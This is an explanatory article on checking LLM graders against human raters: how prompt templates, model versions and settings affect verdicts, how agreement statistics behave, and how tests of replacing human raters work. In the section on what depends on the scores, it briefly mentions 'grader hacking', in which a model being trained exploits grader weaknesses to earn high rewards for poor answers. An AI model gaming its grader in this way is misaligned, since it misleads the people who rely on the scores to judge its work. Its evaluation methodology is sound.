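# Agreement with human raters as a check on LLM graders, and how changes to the prompt template affect it

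## What an LLM grader is and why it is checked against human raters

An LLM grader is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, set up to score or label answers, usually those of another language model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called the approach "LLM-as-a-judge", and other writers speak of judges or autograders. Developers trust a grader mostly because its scores or labels agree with those people gave to a sample of the same answers. But developers also keep editing their graders, for example by rewording an instruction, adding a line to the marking criteria, or moving from a five-point scale to a ten-point one. Agreement measured before an edit may not hold afterwards, so someone has to check it again.

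Many answers can be graded without an LLM. A program can compare a sum with the known result or run code against tests. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, recommends such checks where possible because they are fast, cheap and reproducible. They are also brittle. The guide mentions a benchmark whose grading code penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Essays, summaries and advice often have no stored answer to compare with. People can mark them, but this is slow and costs money, so LLM graders are used as a cheaper substitute.

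### What goes in and what comes out

An LLM grader receives a prompt template, a fixed text into which one item is inserted. The item is typically a question and an answer, sometimes with a reference solution. The grader returns a verdict, often after written reasoning, and a program extracts the verdict from the output.

The verdict can be a pass or a fail, as it is by default in Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's documentation page *Model Grading*, the grader finishes with C for a correct answer or I for an incorrect one. Users can also turn on partial credit, which normally counts as half a point.

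The grader's output can also be a score on a scale, and scales vary. A sample template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 10, while one in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100 and allows only the number, without an explanation.

A grader can also compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, with or without the option of a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly as models are added, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Scoring each answer separately avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues pointed out that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to change more than pairwise choices when someone replaces the model behind the grader.

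### The parts of a template

Here is a short template for marking answers to school science questions, split into its parts.

| Part | Text in the template |
|---|---|
| Role line | You are an experienced secondary-school science teacher. |
| Criterion | Judge how accurately and completely the answer explains what the question is about. Ignore spelling and length. |
| Scale | Use whole numbers from 1 to 5. 1: mostly wrong. 3: right in outline, with a gap or an error. 5: correct and complete. |
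| Slots for the item | Question: {question} Answer: {answer} |
| Answer format | Write one or two sentences of reasoning. Then finish with a line that contains only "Score:" and the number. |

The curly brackets mark the slots. For each item, software replaces them with the question (say, "Why does the Moon have phases?") and a pupil's or a model's answer. The rest of the template stays the same for all items.

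The criterion and scale together make up the rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of ten governments that succeeded the network of AI safety institutes, gives a stricter definition in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It defines a rubric as a set of discrete scoring levels, each with explicit criteria that a response must meet, developed with help from domain experts. The template above falls slightly short of that standard because it leaves levels 2 and 4 undefined.

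The criterion can differ from item to item. Inspect has a slot for it, so one question can require the answer to name Paris and the next can require something else. For tests of behaviour, the criterion is usually part of the fixed text. UK AISI gives an example for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to confirm whatever the user already believes. In that example, "correct" means that the response does *not* reinforce the user's false belief, so removing the "not" would change the meaning of every verdict.

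The program that extracts the grader's verdict depends on the answer format. If a developer changes the format without updating the program, the program will be unable to read the verdicts. Inspect treats such an answer as unscored and leaves it out of the average, which shrinks the sample. The grading service described in OpenAI's *Graders* converts any non-numeric output to zero, which lowers the average.

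### Why the grader is more than the model

A grader includes a prompt and settings as well as a model, so naming only the model ("we graded with GPT-5"), as people often do, leaves out most of what determines the score. The OpenAI page shows a whole grader as a single object, although OpenAI is now retiring the service. The example contains a dated model version (o4-mini-2025-04-16), the prompt text with its slots, a score range of 0 to 1, a pass threshold of 0.5, and settings for how much text and reasoning the model may produce. Its rubric gives 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, 0.5 for an answer of somewhat similar meaning, and 0 otherwise. Moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 would turn every answer that scored 0.5 from a pass into a fail, even though the model's output had not changed.

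*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, defines a judge as a model plus a rubric. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system, defines it as the combination of model and version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding (the procedure that picks each next word) and threshold. It treats validation as applying to that whole combination. The longer definition seems the right one for deciding whether an old check still applies, because changing any component can change a verdict.

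Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, write the score of an item $x$ as $j = m_p(x)$, where $m$ is the model and $p$ the prompt. Editing the prompt to $p'$ gives a different function, $m_{p'}$, even though the model is the same. The two functions may agree on nearly every item, but a comparison of $m_p$ with human scores includes no scores from $m_{p'}$.

A grader's settings also affect its grades. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and Inspect leaves it at the model provider's default, often 1.0, unless the user sets it. Grades for borderline answers can then differ between runs. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation, but NAAIMES warn that some remains, for example because of how a provider batches requests. If the user names no grader model, Inspect uses the model under evaluation to grade its own answers. Two models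 tested this way have different graders, so a gap between their scores could come from either the answers or the grading.

Even a grader's printed prompt can misrepresent how the grader was run. In the pairwise template printed in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the model must choose a response and may declare a tie only if the two are truly indistinguishable. In the protocol that was actually run, a tie was a regular option and the model was also asked for a confidence rating. The software enforced those options, so copying the printed prompt alone would have produced a different grader.

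### Why human labels are the reference

The judgement of people who know the subject or have to use the answer is the best available measure of whether advice is helpful or a summary keeps what matters. Zheng and colleagues therefore treated human evaluation as the gold standard for human preferences, and Anthropic and NAAIMES tell evaluators to check model graders against human judgement.

The reference labels may not fully reflect human judgment, however. When three or more experts have labelled the data, Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* advises using the majority label for each item and giving the grader the same rubric that the experts used. The majority label hides how divided the experts were. Other labels are treated as ground truth even though nobody read the answer to assign them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) calls these labels "provenance-inherited". For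 example, an answer may be labelled bad because a developer instructed a model to write a bad one. A grader can match such labels by detecting surface traces of how the text was produced, in which case its agreement with them is little evidence that it agrees with people.

Human marking is too slow to cover everything, so a small labelled sample has to support a large number of verdicts that nobody checks. Take the science template again, and count a score of 4 or 5 as a pass. A developer has 20,000 answers. Teachers mark 300 of them, drawn at random, and the grader marks them all. On the 300, the developer can count how often the grader passes an answer that the teachers fail, and how often it fails one that they pass. Those two error rates then serve as estimates for the other 19,700 answers. (Which summary of the comparison to report is a problem of its own, since the common agreement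 statistics can differ sharply on the same data.)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a calibration set with both human and LLM labels and a test set with only LLM labels. Their main analysis assumes that the two sets come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of answers in the same proportions, though they relax this assumption later in the paper. They also treat the human label as the truth and assume that raters either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule.

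*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a more modest role for the grader. The grader rates every item, people rate a subsample, and the human ratings are used to correct the final estimate, whereas many studies use them once to justify replacing the raters. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) takes a similar approach to items that keep arriving, using a limited number of human audits to correct the bias of the LLM's labels. Both designs make better use of the human labels, but neither makes labels collected for one grader valid for another. If one grader marked the teachers' 300 answers and a different one marks the next 20,000, the measured error rates describe only the first grader.

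### Two meanings of "calibration"

JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines calibration as two steps carried out "under specified conditions". The first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the values that standards provide, and the second uses that relation to turn a new reading into a measurement result. For an LLM grader, the human labels are the standard and the raw score is the reading. Subasic and colleagues use the word in this way, for a mapping from grader scores to human scores fitted on a small labelled set. If answers that get a 4 from the grader mostly get a 3 from people, the mapping turns 4 into 3. Developers also use the word more loosely, for rewriting the prompt template until the grader's scores come close to the experts'.

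In the other sense, a model is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the predictions it makes with confidence $p$ are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can tell from its confidence which answers are wrong.

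The two meanings of "calibration" are easy to confuse when the model is itself a grader. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) is about whether a judge's confidence in a verdict matches how often the verdict is right, although its title suggests matching scores to human scores. A pass-or-fail grader that always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time meets that condition, but it could still pass far more answers than people would if most of its errors were lenient. Another grader's scores could match the human ones closely even though it reports 99% confidence in every verdict, including the wrong ones. From here on, "calibration" without a qualifier means matching scores to the human reference.

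### What depends on the scores

LLM graders were first used to compare chat assistants, and comparing models is still a main use. Product teams run the same kind of test before they switch to a new model. In safety work, Inspect's documentation lists sycophancy, toxicity and refusal among the behaviours a model can grade, and NAAIMES give the risk of cyber misuse as one reason for running an evaluation.

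In reinforcement fine-tuning, which adjusts a model towards outputs with higher rewards, the grader's score is the reward, so a change in the grader changes what the model learns. OpenAI warns of "grader hacking", in which the model being trained exploits weaknesses in the grader to get high scores for answers that human experts rate poorly. Schools and testing bodies have a different interest in LLM graders, as markers of essays. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines LLMs in this role, using questions that examiners have long asked about human markers, such as how severe each one is.

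The same shift in scores can be harmless in one of these uses and harmful in another. If a grader becomes half a point stricter on every answer, the ranking of models by average score doesn't change, but an essay that was just above the pass mark now fails.

### Four things that can change after the check

Developers usually change the template on purpose, but a team that relies on the default template can also get a new one by updating its software. For example, Inspect's current default templates put a random code on the markers around each field to prevent forged markers in a graded answer, and the default prompts are about 150 tokens (word fragments) longer than in earlier versions.

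Most graders run on a provider's servers, so the provider can change the model without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes how this can mislead a team that monitors a product with a grader. The dashboard presents scores as if the grader never changed, so a falling score looks like a worse product when the provider may only have replaced the model. The team then risks rolling back a product that works well, or attributing a real decline to the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes the instrument from the standard, since a new judge model changes the instrument but can leave the standard the same.

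The items being graded change when users ask new kinds of questions or the models under test write differently. For example, the science grader may have agreed with the teachers on short answers from pupils, but then be given long, fluent answers from a chatbot that contain confidently stated errors. The error rates from the old sample may no longer hold, even though the grader's model, template and settings are the same.

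The human raters can change too. New people join, someone rewrites their guidelines, or the same people get tired. Anthropic's guide lists reviewer fatigue and a change of reviewers as influences on the quality of manual review. When such changes shift the standard the grader is compared against, a grader that has stayed the same will appear to have drifted.

A drop in agreement looks much the same whichever of the four caused it, so telling them apart requires holding some of them fixed. Li proposes keeping a set of items with frozen human labels, called an anchor set, and having the current grader rescore it at regular intervals. New items and new raters can't affect that comparison, so a lasting shift beyond run-to-run noise points to the grader. If both the template and the model version have changed, separating their effects takes another run, with the old template on the new model or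 the new template on the old one. That is possible only if the team kept the old template and the provider still offers the old model. This is a practical reason to follow NAAIMES's advice to record the model version, prompt template and scoring settings with every run.

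## How agreement with human raters is measured

After the teachers and the science grader have marked the same 300 answers, the team needs a statistic that summarizes how well the two sets of marks agree, so that it can compare agreement before and after an edit to the prompt template. The choice of statistic affects which changes in the grader the team will notice, because one common statistic can be 0 while another is 1 on the same marks.

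### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the grader and the human reference give the same label. For $n$ items with grader labels $g_i$ and human labels $h_i$, it is

$$p_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{g_i = h_i\},$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The figure is easy to explain, but a grader can get part of it for nothing. If the teachers fail 90% of the answers, a grader that fails every answer unread agrees with them 90% of the time.

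Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters with the same label frequencies would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{gk}\,p_{hk}.$$

Here $p_{gk}$ is the share of items that the grader labels $k$, and $p_{hk}$ is the same share for the human reference. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. The grader that fails everything has $p_o = 0.9$ and $p_e = 0.9$, so its kappa is 0.

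Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. A disagreement counts as 1 for plain categories and can be the squared difference for scores. Alpha works with more than two raters and with missing labels. A grader that passes more answers than the teachers loses slightly more on alpha than on kappa, because alpha calculates chance disagreement from everyone's pooled labels, while kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies.

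### Scores on a scale

Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa makes larger disagreements cost more:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\,o_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}\,p_{gj}\,p_{hk}}.$$

In this formula, $o_{jk}$ is the share of items scored $j$ by the grader and $k$ in the human reference. The usual quadratic weights are $w_{jk} = (j-k)^2$, so an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one.

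Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2\,\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}.$$

Pearson correlation subtracts each rater's mean, which removes differences in severity, and divides by each rater's standard deviation, which removes differences in how much of the scale they use. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks.

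The intraclass correlation splits the variation in scores into parts that come from the items, from the raters' severity and from everything else:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

This form of the ICC measures absolute agreement. The consistency form omits $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$, so differences in rater severity don't affect it. "ICC = 0.9" is therefore hard to interpret unless the writer says which form they used.

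Suppose the teachers score five answers 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the grader scores each answer one point lower.

| Statistic | Value for the strict grader | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.00 | Chance, and the size of each error |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.25 | The size of each error |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.68 | Whether the grader is strict or lenient |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.65 | Whether the grader is strict or lenient |
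| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | Severity, and how much of the scale each rater uses |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | Severity |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.72 | Whether the grader is strict or lenient |

If 4 is the pass mark, the teachers pass two answers and the grader passes one, although the correlation is perfect. The average of grader score minus human score (here −1) is easy to report and shows the direction of the error, which none of the seven figures does.

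The statistics that do reflect severity also depend on how varied the answers are, and the same error lowers them more when the answers are similar. If the teachers' scores had been 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the grader had still scored each answer one point lower, weighted kappa would have been 0.32 instead of 0.68.

A grader can rank models well despite poor agreement with human raters, because an error that affects every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had eleven LLMs and two string-matching programs mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. They measured agreement with Scott's pi, a relative of kappa that pools the two raters' label frequencies. The small model Mistral 7B reached a pi of only 0.66, while individual human raters reached 0.96 against their own majority vote. Yet Mistral 7B's ranking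 of the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. A program that only checked whether each answer contained the reference answer had a pi of 0.64 and a rank correlation of 0.99.

Thakur and colleagues also warned that judges with more than 90% raw agreement can give scores over 10 points away from the human ones. This is impossible on a single set of pass-or-fail labels, because two pass rates can't differ by more than the share of items on which the labels differ. They presumably meant 90% agreement averaged over the nine models. A judge can then do well overall and badly on one model, so averaged agreement is a poor guide to the error in any one model's score.

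### Pass-or-fail grades and the base rate

For pass-or-fail labels, all of these statistics are calculated from four counts: good answers the grader passes, good answers it fails, bad answers it passes, and bad answers it fails. Sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

A hypothetical grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 grades two batches of 1,000 answers each. Half of the answers in the first batch are good, and a tenth of those in the second are good.

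| | 500 good, 500 bad | 100 good, 900 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers: passed / failed | 450 / 50 | 90 / 10 |
| Bad answers: passed / failed | 100 / 400 | 180 / 720 |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Share of passed answers that are good | 0.82 | 0.33 |

The grader makes each kind of error at the same rate in both batches, but kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.40. Chance agreement is higher in the second batch because both the grader and the human reference fail most answers there. A team that edited the template between the two batches could easily blame the edit for the drop.

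The lower kappa does reflect a real problem, though. In the second batch, two out of three answers that the grader passed are bad, which matters a great deal to anyone using it to pick out good answers. Kappa describes a grader on a particular mix of good and bad answers. Sensitivity and specificity change less when the mix changes, provided that the good and bad answers remain about as hard to recognise.

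Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend judging graders by balanced accuracy when the aim is to compare models. Their argument starts from the share of answers that a grader will pass. If a share $x$ of a model's answers is good, the grader reports

$$y = \text{sensitivity}\cdot x + (1-\text{specificity})\,(1-x).$$

Writing this for two models and subtracting gives

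$$\Delta y = (\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)\,\Delta x = J\,\Delta x,$$

where $J$ is Youden's index, a statistic from medical testing. The grader in the table has $J = 0.70$. It reports 55% for a model with 50% good answers and 27% for a model with 10%, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 28. (The same equation, run backwards, can correct the scores.) Balanced accuracy equals $(J+1)/2$ and therefore always ranks graders in the same order as $J$.

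In one of their cases, from safety testing, two judges looked for violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has higher raw agreement (0.90 against 0.85), but A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). B also has the higher kappa, calculated from the same counts (0.42 against 0.38).

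Judges A and B are about equally useful for telling apart two models with violation rates near 8%. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, but they consider only the slope $J$, not noise. With $n$ responses per model, the standard error of a reported rate $y$ is $\sqrt{y(1-y)/n}$. This is larger for A because it flags 19.6% of the responses, while B flags 11.6%. Dividing each judge's $J$ by $\sqrt{y(1-y)}$ to account for this noise gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B.

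They also ran 100,000 simulated choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of them, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement and 61.7% for F1, a common score that ignores correctly rejected items. The simulation drew each judge's error rates evenly from 0 to 1, so many of the simulated judges were worse than a coin toss. The size of balanced accuracy's advantage could be quite different among competent graders.

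### 85% agreement beside a kappa of 0.48

Much of the evidence on agreement comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Human experts compared pairs of chatbot answers to these questions and chose the better one or declared a tie. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. JudgeBench has 350 answer pairs labeled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The study used a single pairwise template to produce about 541,000 judgments.

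On MT-Bench, the graders' raw agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.85 and their kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had raw agreement of 0.848 and a kappa of 0.489. Krippendorff's alpha was never more than about 0.02 below kappa. Norman and colleagues call the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They reason that with three balanced labels (first answer better, second better, tie), chance agreement is about one third, so raw agreement of 80 to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

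With raw agreement $p_o = 0.85$ and chance agreement $p_e = 1/3$, kappa is 0.78, not 0.48. A kappa of 0.48 with the same chance agreement implies raw agreement of about 0.65. If raw agreement is 0.85, a kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 0.71, far more than balanced labels can produce.

Most of the remaining gap between Norman and colleagues' raw agreement and their kappa comes from how ties are counted. The raw figure leaves out every pair that the human called a tie, while the kappa apparently keeps those pairs. Zheng and colleagues (2023) reported raw agreement on MT-Bench both ways. When GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, it agreed with the experts on 66% of first-turn votes with ties included and 85% without them. The 85% figure also excludes pairs that GPT-4 called ties, so it isn't exactly comparable to Norman and colleagues' raw figure. With chance agreement of one third,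 66% gives a kappa of 0.49.

So of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48, about 20 come from leaving out the ties and about 17 from the correction for chance. If chance agreement was really 0.40, because ties were rarer than the other labels, then leaving out the ties accounts for 16 points and the correction for 21, so the ties still explain roughly half of the gap.

On RewardBench, chance agreement should be about one half, because the human labels contain no ties and Norman and colleagues randomised the order of the answers. If so, the gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the share of disagreements. The graders' raw agreement averages 0.91, so the gap should be 9 points. The reported average is about 10, so the correction for chance explains nearly all of the gap on this benchmark.

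The randomisation was necessary because the standard loading script puts every preferred answer first. Without it, the human label is the same for every item, which is the most extreme case of the base-rate problem. Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, so kappa is 0 for every grader, however accurate.

Excluding ties can also hide a difference between templates. Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-4 with a second template that scored each answer separately, and then turned the scores into comparisons. With ties included, agreement with the experts was 66% for the pairwise template and 60% for the scoring template, but without ties it was 85% for both. Excluding ties left 64% of the votes for the pairwise template and 58% for the scoring template, which produced more ties. Where at least one side had declared a tie, the pairwise grader and the experts agreed only about 32% of the time,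 calculated from the vote counts.

A grader's agreement with itself is separate from its agreement with human raters. Norman and colleagues ran the same comparisons three to five times and found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest repeat reliability of all on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992. It also had the worst position bias. To measure this bias, they showed each pair of answers in both orders and calculated how far the first answer's share of wins was from 0.5. An unbiased grader scores 0. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, so the answer in one position won about 69% of the time, though the measure doesn't show which position. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Repeating an identical prompt can't reveal this bias, because the bias repeats too.

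Agreement on one set of items does not reliably predict agreement on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.28. The MT-Bench kappas are so close together that small differences move a grader several places. The benchmarks also test different things, human preference on MT-Bench and correctness on JudgeBench.

### Comparison with human–human agreement

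By a widely used rule of thumb from 1977, a kappa of 0.48 is "moderate", but the rule doesn't account for how far people agree on the task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports 66% agreement among three experts on 120 MT-Bench comparisons, with a kappa of 0.49 (in Fleiss's version, which handles more than two raters). The graders that Norman and colleagues tested therefore agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. On the trivia questions of Thakur and colleagues, people matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so a grader at 90% falls well short of human agreement.

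Zheng and colleagues found that two experts agreed on 63% of the first-part votes with ties and 81% without, slightly below GPT-4's 66% and 85%. This doesn't show that GPT-4 judged better than the experts, because any grader that usually sides with the majority will agree with people more often than the average pair of people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this in an appendix with three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human–human agreement is one third, while a grader that votes A agrees with two of the three people and scores two thirds.

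A fairer upper limit is how often individual experts agreed with the majority vote, which was 81% with ties and 90% without. GPT-4 fell 15 points short of this limit with ties and 5 points short without them. Excluding ties again changes the conclusion, from a grader with much room for improvement to one close to the limit.

Agreement also depends on how difficult the items are. GPT-4 and the experts agreed on about 70% of the non-tied votes when two chatbots were close in quality, and on nearly all of them when one was far better. A developer can raise an agreement figure considerably by choosing easier pairs, so the rate of agreement between humans has to be measured on the same items as the grader's.

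### Tests of whether a grader can replace a rater

The alternative annotator test turns the comparison with human raters into a yes-or-no decision. It needs at least three human raters and, by its designers' estimate, 50 to 100 items. With three teachers it works like this:

1. Hold out one teacher. For each answer, compute the share of the other teachers who gave the same label as the grader, and the share who gave the same label as the held-out teacher. (For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores instead.)
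2. Count how often the grader does at least as well as the held-out teacher, and call that share $\rho^f$. Count how often the teacher does at least as well as the grader, and call it $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f$ is significantly larger than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of the grader. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
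4. Repeat this with each of the other teachers held out, and correct the results for having run several related tests.
5. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the teachers, which with three teachers means two.

The result depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. Suppose that on 100 answers the grader does better than the held-out teacher 12 times, worse 18 times and equally well 70 times. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.82 and $\rho^h$ is 0.88. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the test statistic is about −2.6, a clear win for the grader even though the teacher did better more often. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is about −0.7, and the grader doesn't win. A pass means the grader is good enough given what it saves, so a report of a pass should state $\varepsilon$.

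A grader that fails the test isn't necessarily worse than people. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets with a basic template, and none passed on MT-Bench, even though GPT-4o matched the majority vote 68% of the time. Each expert had labelled only 82 of the comparisons on average, and each comparison had about two labels, so holding out one expert often left only one other label to compare against. When the remaining raters disagree a lot, the test rarely has enough statistical power to show that the model wins.

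Changing the prompt template can make a failing grader pass. On SummEval, a dataset of scored summaries, GPT-4o-mini won against none of the three experts with the basic template. After Calderon and colleagues added four worked examples to the prompt, it won against an average of 77% of them across repeated samples of 100 items.

The test also requires a record of which rater gave which label, but many datasets don't include one or spread the items over hundreds of raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet the test's requirements. Its replacement test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the grader's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The grader passes if the drop in alpha is reliably smaller than a tenth of the human disagreement. If the humans'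 alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha with the grader's labels included has to stay reliably above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues could check the test's results on one set of images with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and template that were at least as accurate as the average human rater passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test is less reliable when human raters barely agree. Once human alpha is below 0.1, the allowance is so large that a grader giving random labels starts to pass, so the researchers advise against using the test when human alpha is under 0.2.

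Across 18 models and 20 datasets, graders passed in 71 of 201 cases with a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 75 with a plain one. When each grader used the best of up to five prompting methods, the number rose to 95. Part of that increase is probably luck, because the best method was chosen on the same items used to decide whether the grader passed. The prompting method changed fewer verdicts than one might expect from the SummEval example, and the dataset mattered far more.

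Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, ask whether a grader stands out from a group of human raters. Three experts and 54 models scored 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, and 36 models reached it. Since correlation ignores severity, the next step takes the model's average kappa with the three experts and expresses it as a distance from the human–human average:

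$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{LLM}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}.$$

The 23 models with $z$ between −1 and 1 count as "human-like", and the 4 with $z$ above 1 count as "super-consistent". Han and colleagues show why both steps are needed with an invented grader that scores everything 0.3 points too low. Its correlation is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45, so it fails.

The correlation filter and the check on kappa are useful, but the line between "human-like" and "super-consistent" carries little information. The spread $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ comes from only three numbers, the kappas of the three possible pairs of experts, and one unit of $z$ corresponds to only about 0.02 of kappa. GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while another model counts as super-consistent with 0.804. The paper gives the human average as 0.801, but its $z$ values fit an average near 0.78. A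 kappa above the human average may also only mean that a model agrees with the majority when the experts split, for example when they vote A, A and B.

### How many labels an agreement figure needs

An agreement figure from a random sample of $n$ independent items has a standard error of $\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/n}$, and about 95% of samples give a figure within two standard errors of the true value. When the labels are balanced, dividing that standard error by $1-p_e$ gives a good approximation of the standard error of kappa. The table applies these formulas to the grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80.

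| Labelled answers | Raw agreement of 0.85 (half good) | Kappa of 0.70 (half good) | Sensitivity of 0.90 (a tenth good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 0.10 | ± 0.20 | only 5 good answers |
| 200 | ± 0.05 | ± 0.10 | ± 0.13 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.02 | ± 0.04 | ± 0.06 |

With 50 labels, a measured agreement of 85% is compatible with true agreement from 75% to 95%, and kappa could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90. Even with 200 labels, two graders at 85% and 81% are hard to tell apart. The last column shows how uncertain sensitivity becomes when good answers are rare, because only the good answers count towards it. Deliberately labelling more of the rare class reduces this uncertainty without biasing sensitivity or specificity, but raw agreement and kappa then describe the artificial mix.

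A team comparing two templates should run both on the same labelled answers. Suppose an edit makes the grader wrong on 10 of 200 answers it used to get right, and right on 6 it used to get wrong. Agreement falls by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. If each template had its own sample of 200 answers, the margin would be about 7 points. The paired comparison also shows that 16 verdicts changed, while the two agreement figures show only a net loss of 4.

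These margins are often too small because they assume that each label adds independent information. The thousands of expert votes on MT-Bench, for example, concern answers to just 80 questions, and a grader that misunderstands one question is likely to misjudge several answers to it. Drawing whole questions at random, with all their answers, and recalculating the statistic many times gives a more accurate margin.

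## What theory says happens when the template changes

A grader's sensitivity and specificity determine the pass rate it reports for any true pass rate. A team that has measured both can therefore calculate the true rate from the reported one. The same algebra predicts how a template edit affects scores, agreement with human raters, and any correction fitted before the edit.

### Correcting a pass rate for the grader's errors

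Let $\theta$ be the true share of good answers, $q_1$ the grader's sensitivity, $q_0$ its specificity and $J = q_1+q_0-1$ Youden's index. The earlier equation for the pass rate $p$ that a grader reports then becomes

$$p = J\theta + 1 - q_0.$$

Subtracting $1-q_0$ and dividing by $J$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{J}, \qquad \text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

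In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM graders.

Suppose the science grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 and passes 62% of the answers the teachers haven't marked. The corrected rate is $(0.62+0.80-1)/0.70 = 0.60$. This grader overstates the pass rate when fewer than two thirds of the answers are good and understates it when more are, because the good answers it fails then outnumber the bad ones it passes.

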